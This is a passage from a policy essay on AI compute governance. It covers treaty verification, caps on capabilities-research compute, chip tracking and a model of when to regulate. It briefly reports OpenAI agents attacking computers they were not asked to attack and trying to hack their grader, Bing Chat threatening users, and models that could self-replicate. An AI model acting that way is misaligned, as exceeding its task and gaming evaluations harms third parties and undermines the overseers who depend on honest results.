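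Automated research is a harder problem for enforcement. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett writes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research. Scher and colleagues intended the treaty to take effect before then. METR's findings suggest that point is near, at least inside the leading companies.

Monitoring might also detect a violation too late. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to a different international plan, which would deter violators by threatening to destroy their data centres. If detection took several days, rapid AI-driven progress might already have happened, or the violator might have copied the model and its algorithms elsewhere. Scher and colleagues recognise the danger of keeping so many chips. If states dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to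 rebuild them, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI. Their treaty keeps the chips and relies on strong monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules.

A country that refused to join could undo the effort. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which could attract most other states with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. It would pressure the rest with export controls and sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt their AI projects. Neither government wanted such a treaty in 2025, when the proposal was written, so Scher and colleagues also describe a version that begins with sharing information and adds restrictions in stages.

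### Capping the compute spent on capabilities research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. One country could adopt this measure alone. The limit would cover training new models, running experiments, producing training data and running AI systems that help with any of these. The company could use the rest of its compute to serve customers, detect misuse and do safety research.

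Under the rule, each company would log every job on its chips, classify each job as capabilities work or not, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the totals. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% after the change, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

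Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping research compute at 15% of the total from January 2027 would delay runaway, AI-driven progress by a year. Tadepalli's model provides a separate check on this estimate. In the model, cutting research compute from 64% to 15%, a 4.3-fold reduction, would slow software progress to about half its former pace if labour stayed the same, so a year's delay would take two years to build up. If the cap reduced AI labour by the same proportion, because AI researchers also need chips, progress would fall to about a quarter of its former pace and the delay would build up in 16 months. Their estimate is therefore reasonable if companies keep to the cap for longer than a year.

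One advantage of a percentage cap over a training threshold is that developers can't escape it by improving their algorithms. But the cap allows more research compute as companies buy more chips. If a company's total compute doubled every year, 15% of it would equal the amount the company used for research before the cap after about two years. Larsen and Dean say that a year is most likely too little to prevent disaster, and want governments to use that time to prepare something more durable.

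The cap would have far smaller downsides than the treaty, since customers would get more computing power at once and lose only earlier access to better models. Still, IFP, a Washington think tank, warns that slowing AI could seriously delay economic growth and cures for diseases. It proposes that companies shift resources only after automated research crosses a threshold that careful analysis has linked to severe risks. This would avoid slowing AI too early, but somebody would have to recognise the threshold in time.

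Taking compute from capabilities research may not be the best way to supply safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research. In a case with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety early on reduced that chance to 51%. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by less than one further percentage point. These results depend on assumed values for how quickly safety research reduces danger, and the model does not cover a government's later control over hardware. If a laboratory takes the compute from its customers, its algorithms improve as fast as before and compute rules lose leverage just as quickly.

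The cap's main weakness is that companies would have an incentive to mislabel their work. Almost any safety project can teach a company something about building better models. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore recommend counting doubtful cases as capabilities work and ignoring jobs that use little compute. An earlier version of the plan, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), avoided having to separate safety work from capabilities work. It suggested that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to research whose code and results they would publish. A company could hardly use published research to get ahead of its competitors, but any efficiency gains in that research would reach everyone.

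A company could also hide work on rented computers. On the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that basic audits could not withstand such pressure, but think stricter ones could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which would weaken the cap without making it useless. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) is more sceptical, and argues that calling for a slower pace is much easier than defending any of the flawed mechanisms for achieving it.

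One option is to start with audits of how companies allocate their compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research requires such audits, because without them a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody checks. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute, such as a ban on companies using their newest models for AI research until several months after training. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a compute cap to slow progress immediately and a delay of this kind to have more effect in the long run, and they would ideally combine the two.

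Chinese developers would not have to obey an American cap, but Lifland and colleagues argue that it would still slow them, because they would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new algorithms to steal. Parrack adds that the United States has about nine times China's compute, so it could match or double China's use of compute for research and still have most of its chips left for other uses. These arguments are fairly strong if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but weaker if the aim is to keep everyone below a dangerous level, because Chinese companies would still reach that level later. A cap on the largest companies would also not restrict academic and independent research, including research that needs only a few GPUs.

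### Tracking chips and controlling the machines that make them

Governments can also keep more of the world's AI hardware where they could regulate it later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett recommends that every new AI chip contain a tamper-resistant device that continually proves the chip's location, and that the chip stop working without that proof. Under the proposal, governments would limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. Countries that make chipmaking equipment would export it only to places likely to accept inspections later, which would keep the number of factories to monitor small.

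These steps leave AI developers free to train whatever they like, so the immediate drawbacks are small. Still, equipment makers would lose customers, small companies would depend more on a few cloud providers, and foreign buyers might distrust a chip that can shut itself down. A government that could disable chips abroad would also hold considerable power over other countries' economies. Some of those countries would try to make their own chips, as China is already doing. Barnett replies that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, which would give governments time even if the effort eventually succeeded.

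Chips already in use, which have no such device, are a bigger gap. Scher and colleagues doubt that software updates could solve this, because an owner who wanted to hide could choose not to install them. Investigators would have to find these chips through sales records, electricity use and informants. A rival might also keep its military sites closed to inspectors. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust, but he doubts that today's leaders would do the same until they felt a similar danger.

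Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters to make it harder to train large models across many small ones. Internet providers could watch for the heavy traffic that distributed training produces, although a skilled developer might disguise it.

Tracking keeps a rule enforceable through more algorithmic progress, though it does not slow that progress. Suppose that inspectors can now find clusters of 1,000 H100s and that tracking would let them find any cluster larger than 16. A given training run would remain detectable for almost four years longer if the compute it needs falls 3-fold a year, and for less than two years longer if it falls 10-fold.

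## Does declining leverage justify regulating now?

If compute rules weaken with time, governments have a reason to adopt them early, but they also have a reason to wait, because they will know more about the danger later. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is carrying out SB 53, calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which responding too early may entrench ineffective policies and delaying may leave society exposed to serious risks.

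*Metis AI* (2026), a paper about tasks that resist automation, summarises two of the main economic results on irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher argued in 1974 that when the consequences of such a decision are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently later has a value of its own, which they called quasi-option value. In 1994, Dixit and Pindyck compared an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option. Whoever commits gives up the freedom to choose later, so the case for committing should be much stronger than usual.

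Both results favour the choice that is easier to undo. They support waiting if a compute rule would be hard to repeal, and acting early if lost leverage would be hard to recover. Climate policy involves the same conflict. A chapter of *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares cutting emissions now with waiting for a better estimate of how strongly emissions affect the climate. Waiting can be best when researchers learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a high risk of sudden, lasting change favour early action.

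### A two-period model

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a government can adopt a compute rule now or wait until it learns whether a danger is real. The danger is real with probability p and would cause harm H if nobody acted. The rule costs c. It removes a share e of the harm if the government adopts it now, but only λe if the government adopts it later. Here λ is the share of the rule's leverage that survives the wait. The expected losses are:

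acting now = c + p × (1 − e) × H

waiting = p × [c + (1 − λe) × H]

A government that acts now always pays for the rule, while one that waits pays only if the danger turns out to be real. Acting now is better if

p × e × (1 − λ) × H > (1 − p) × c

The left side is the expected harm that a late rule would fail to prevent, and the right side is the expected cost of regulating against a danger that does not exist.

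Suppose p = 0.1, H = 100, e = 0.8 and c = 3. A third choice is to wait but spend 0.5 on preparation, such as chip tracking, which keeps λ at 0.9 in the meantime.

| Choice | Leverage left after the wait (λ) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | – | 5.0 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Prepare, then wait | 0.9 | 3.6 |

These invented numbers only illustrate how the answer changes with the inputs. With them, acting now is better than simply waiting if the rule would lose more than about a third of its leverage during the wait. If it would lose half without preparation, preparing while waiting is best.

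Preparation can also make sense to people who doubt the danger. If λ would otherwise fall to 0.5, preparing is worthwhile whenever p is above about 1.6%. Preparing is better than adopting the full rule at once unless p is above 23%.

λ depends on whether a training run still needs a cluster that inspectors can find, so it can't be calculated directly from the rate at which algorithms improve. After a three-year delay, λ could still be high if the compute needed halves each year, but close to zero if it falls 10-fold each year.

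Three other assumptions affect the result:

- The model assumes that no harm occurs during the wait. If more than about a quarter of the harm came before the government learned the truth, acting now would be better than waiting even with λ at 0.9.
- It assumes that the government repeals a mistaken rule as soon as it learns that the danger is not real. If the rule stayed in force and eventually cost more than 4.4 instead of 3, waiting would be better even with λ at 0.5.
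- It assumes that waiting reveals the truth. Suppose instead that a government sometimes fails to recognise a real danger and does nothing. If that happened more than about 20% of the time, acting now would be better than preparing and waiting.

### Would waiting reveal the danger?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that demands strong evidence before it regulates may make that evidence harder to obtain. Companies know the most about their own failures and have little reason to publish them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. A period without accidents can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and that record led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

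Casper and colleagues also warn that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. That history is a reason to check who is asking for delay, but it does not show that any particular request is wrong. The researchers they criticise asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". A duty to report test results hardly fits that description, so the two sides disagree less about reporting than about restrictions.

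Events in 2026 suggest that some warnings do arrive in time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei describes how a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers they had not been asked to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei cites the incident as one of two reasons companies must slow down. California's proposals to strengthen SB 53 also followed such incidents.

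Hacking produces many small failures before a large one, which makes it unusually easy to learn from. There might be no comparable warning before a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A warning also doesn't guarantee a response, because governments have to agree on what it means and then pass a law.

### Developments that governments could not undo

The case for acting before the evidence is complete depends on which losses are permanent. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI and judges how easily they could reverse each one:

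| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | States refuse inspections; someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; governments lack the will to punish violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes make agreement harder |
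| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms improve; new approaches to AI need much less training compute; somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases such a model; somebody releases a model that can survive and spread without human help |

Some of the reversible developments could still cause permanent damage. A state that refuses inspections today may accept them after a change of leadership, but by then somebody could have trained a dangerous model there. According to Barnett's analysis, eight of the 15 developments could lead directly to such a model.

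Barnett expects no clear sign before the point of no return, partly because researchers cannot reliably test whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help build a harmful successor, even if it could do little harm directly. Such a model might therefore look like a useful research assistant. He concludes that governments should act early and accept that some of the effort may prove unnecessary.

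Besides tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated, he recommends three steps. The first is to develop monitoring methods that show what chips are doing and can withstand attacks by a hostile state. Most current methods are prototypes. The second is to follow AI progress by requiring developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and by protecting whistleblowers. Governments could go further and place permanent inspectors inside companies, as the US does at nuclear plants. The third is to start talks between the US and China, perhaps by exchanging information about the location of large data centres.

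The reversibility ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements. The discovery of a better algorithm is permanent, but a single improvement may have little effect on what a regulator can control. None of the five steps slows algorithmic progress, so they can delay the loss of leverage but not prevent it.

He describes the costs as relatively small without estimating them. That description seems fair for a chip register and diplomatic talks, but requiring every new chip to shut down unless it can prove its location would be a much larger intervention.

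### Early rules may fix a poor metric in place

A rule adopted before anyone understands the danger may measure the wrong thing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's view that compute thresholds written into law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. The kind of failure she predicted occurred when Claude models advanced the frontier while staying below California's threshold.

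Early decisions also tend to last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses the history of the internet to show how early choices about a technology and its rules can shape both for decades. The report treats this as a reason to think carefully about safety at the start, but it is equally a reason to worry about a bad first choice, because companies, courts and other states build on it. New York and Illinois, for example, adopted California's threshold within about a year.

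Bommasani and colleagues propose letting regulators change the threshold and, if necessary, replace compute with another measure. In comments on the report, the Institute for Law & AI called for rules that regulators can update quickly, regularly and easily, reasoning that a law needs some threshold and that any threshold will become obsolete. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an expert panel that would meet regularly to revise the limits and use tests of existing models to decide how much compute should trigger a rule.

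These proposals answer the objection in principle, but California's legislators removed the power to adjust SB 53's definitions by regulation. A government that expects its legislature to do the same should include the harm from an outdated rule in c. The recent bill to lower California's threshold suggests that revision is possible, though nobody introduced it until SB 53 had been in force for almost a year.

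The risk of choosing a poor metric is a better argument against early restrictions than against early reporting. If a reporting threshold becomes outdated, regulators miss some models and developers file some unnecessary reports. An outdated limit on training can do more harm, because it can block harmless work and permit dangerous work while governments and the public believe they are protected.

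### Do controls speed up their own decline?

A compute rule might encourage developers to find ways of using less compute. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this but note that developers already have a very strong incentive to become more efficient. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, which is sceptical of thresholds, similarly argues that developers will try to reduce compute whether or not a government regulates, because compute costs money. On this view, regulation contributes little to thresholds' loss of value.

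How much regulation adds to the incentive to make algorithms more efficient depends on the rule. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers already have a strong reason to make it cheaper, and avoiding a safety report adds little to that. A strict limit on training compute would add more, because better algorithms would become the only legal way to build a more capable general model. Developers who cannot buy enough chips have the same incentive.

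Countries' incentive to build a rival supply chain also comes mainly from being denied chips. Extra motivation may not speed up China's chipmaking much this decade, but over a longer period, a country that expects to lose access to foreign chips will invest more in replacing them. In the model, this would make e smaller than it appears when the government adopts the rule.

### Saving leverage for a more dangerous stage

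Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the extra time well. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk from AI.

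The model can include this idea by assuming that a rule adopted later does v times as much good, because the extra time comes when researchers can use it best. The share of harm it removes is then λ × v × e. If leverage falls by half but the time gained becomes twice as valuable, a later rule works as well as an early one. With the same invented numbers, the expected loss from waiting falls from 6.3 to 2.3.

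This is a good argument for delaying a pause. A pause has drawbacks that a government or company may be able to accept only once, such as losing a lead over a rival. If no danger appears during an early pause, the public may also be less willing to support another.

It is a much weaker argument for delaying preparation. Registering chips does not use up a country's lead, and without measures like this there may be little leverage left to save. Governments and companies also need practice. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, partly because it lets the company practise the technique.

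Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how long to wait before using the larger measures. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable and prefers a slower pace. But he also says the stage at which extra time is useful has already begun, so his argument about 2023 no longer supports waiting.

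### Unused gains and sudden progress

A limit on training could also store up progress and release it at once. Researchers call the stored progress an overhang. Suppose the largest training runs would normally grow 4-fold a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year. If a law freezes the size of training runs for two years, developers can still use better algorithms, so their effective compute grows 9-fold. When the law ends, larger training runs could increase it another 16-fold at once. If the law instead stops all frontier training while research continues, both gains build up, and effective compute could jump 144-fold.

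AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that rapid progress would follow a compute limit only if the limit ended suddenly or developers found a way round it, and if they could then catch up with where they would otherwise have been. Full catch-up is unlikely, because developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one. New models also bring in the revenue and investment that pay for the next cluster, and a company that cannot use more chips may not buy them.

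*Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that the objection depends on people learning lessons from gradually stronger models that still apply to dangerous ones. Even if they do learn such lessons, and developers catch up completely, a temporary limit still delays dangerous capabilities. The limit makes matters worse only if the sudden jump does more harm than the delay prevents.

A delay at Anthropic suggests that some limits gain very little time. In November 2026, the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks but continued its research. Using a forecasting model, Lifland's group estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If that is right, the company would recover about 95% of the six weeks.

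In his article on verified disclosures, Lifland warns that algorithmic gains could also leak or be stolen while training is on hold, so he prefers limits that slow research as well as training. Under the same forecasting model, barring companies from using each new AI model for capabilities research for 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That estimate assumes the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

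A government that limits training compute can reduce the risk of a sudden jump in AI capabilities by planning how the limit will end. AI Impacts suggests raising the limit gradually, or using audits with safety tests, instead of letting the limit expire on a fixed date. Reporting and chip tracking don't create this risk, because neither restricts training.

### When decline is too fast for compute rules to pay

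A faster decline in leverage lowers λ, which seems to strengthen the case for acting now, but it can also lower e, the share of harm that an immediate rule would prevent. If algorithms improve so quickly that a limit on training stops working within a year or two, the rule may never prevent enough harm to justify adopting it.

With the same invented numbers, doing nothing has an expected loss of 10, and the rule costs 3. Acting now is better only if the rule removes more than 30% of the harm. If it removes 20%, acting now has an expected loss of 11. The argument for urgency is thus most persuasive when leverage declines at a moderate pace. If leverage declines slowly, a government can wait. If it declines extremely fast, the government may do better to spend its money on repairing software or preparing for biological attacks.

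In his 2025 study of research compute, Barnett accepts that compute governance could become ineffective if algorithmic progress continues at its current pace. He thinks it is probably worth slowing AI development somewhat to prevent this, though he admits that restricting algorithmic research would delay AI's benefits as well as its risks. This approach can succeed only if the restrictions slow research in practice.

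Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds by arguing that secret training is very unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government. This is persuasive for today's largest runs, but the argument will weaken as the cost of a given capability falls and many more organisations are able to take that risk.

A rule that works only briefly can be valuable if it works at the right time. A year could be enough to repair critical software or finish an international agreement. A government that adopts a rule for this reason should decide beforehand how to use the year.

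### Which rules does the argument support now?

The case for reporting duties is strong and depends little on declining leverage. Reports cost developers little, and legislators can amend or repeal the duty if it proves useless. Reports also make a government more likely to recognise a real danger. In the model, raising a prepared government's chance of recognising the danger from 50% to 80% would reduce the expected loss by 2.1, equal to most of the cost of the full rule.

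Casper and colleagues consider compute thresholds suitable for deciding which developers must register, because a rule that only requires registration has little downside if it covers a harmless model. Declining leverage is one more reason to introduce such a rule soon, because regulators can list frontier developers much more easily while there are few of them.

Declining leverage most directly supports building monitoring infrastructure now, because chips sold before tracking begins are hard to find later. Monitoring is useful even if a government never limits training, because it also helps enforce export controls.

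The case for acting now is weaker for governments that would never want strict limits. Barnett concedes that comprehensive monitoring may have little use in a system based on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports. Governments can begin with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as a register of new chips, and study location devices before requiring them. In the model, preparation would not be worth its cost if it preserved only a twentieth of the rule's leverage.

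For export controls, the case for acting now depends on the government's goal. If it wants to stay ahead of a rival, better algorithms are not a reason to hurry, since they help both sides. Hardware may still be a reason, because a government can allow a chip to be sold later but can't recall one that has already been sold. However, controls can also push the rival to build its own supply chain, and once it has done so, it will not go back to depending on foreign suppliers. Controls on manufacturing equipment preserve more leverage than controls on finished chips, because they also slow the growth of that supply chain.

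Declining leverage is far from enough to justify a **binding cap** on training. Suppose a cap costs 15 instead of 3 and the other numbers stay the same. Acting now is then better than waiting without preparing only if p is above 27%, and better than preparing and waiting only if p is above 63%. If the harm is ten times as large, the first threshold falls below 4%. People who fear human extinction can therefore favour an immediate cap while others reject it, even if they all agree on how quickly leverage is declining.

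Sastry and colleagues would reserve compute controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and advises against using compute alone to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. An international ban may have to use compute this way anyway, since rival states can count chips more easily than they can agree on a test of danger.

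A legislature could also authorise limits on training now without imposing them, and specify who may activate them, on what evidence, and when they expire. Amodei has proposed something similar, under which the government could block the training or release of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. Suppose such a law reduced the delay in imposing limits from three years to six months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, it would fall about 3-fold during the wait instead of 1,000-fold. A government could abuse this power, so the law would need strict conditions and review by the courts.
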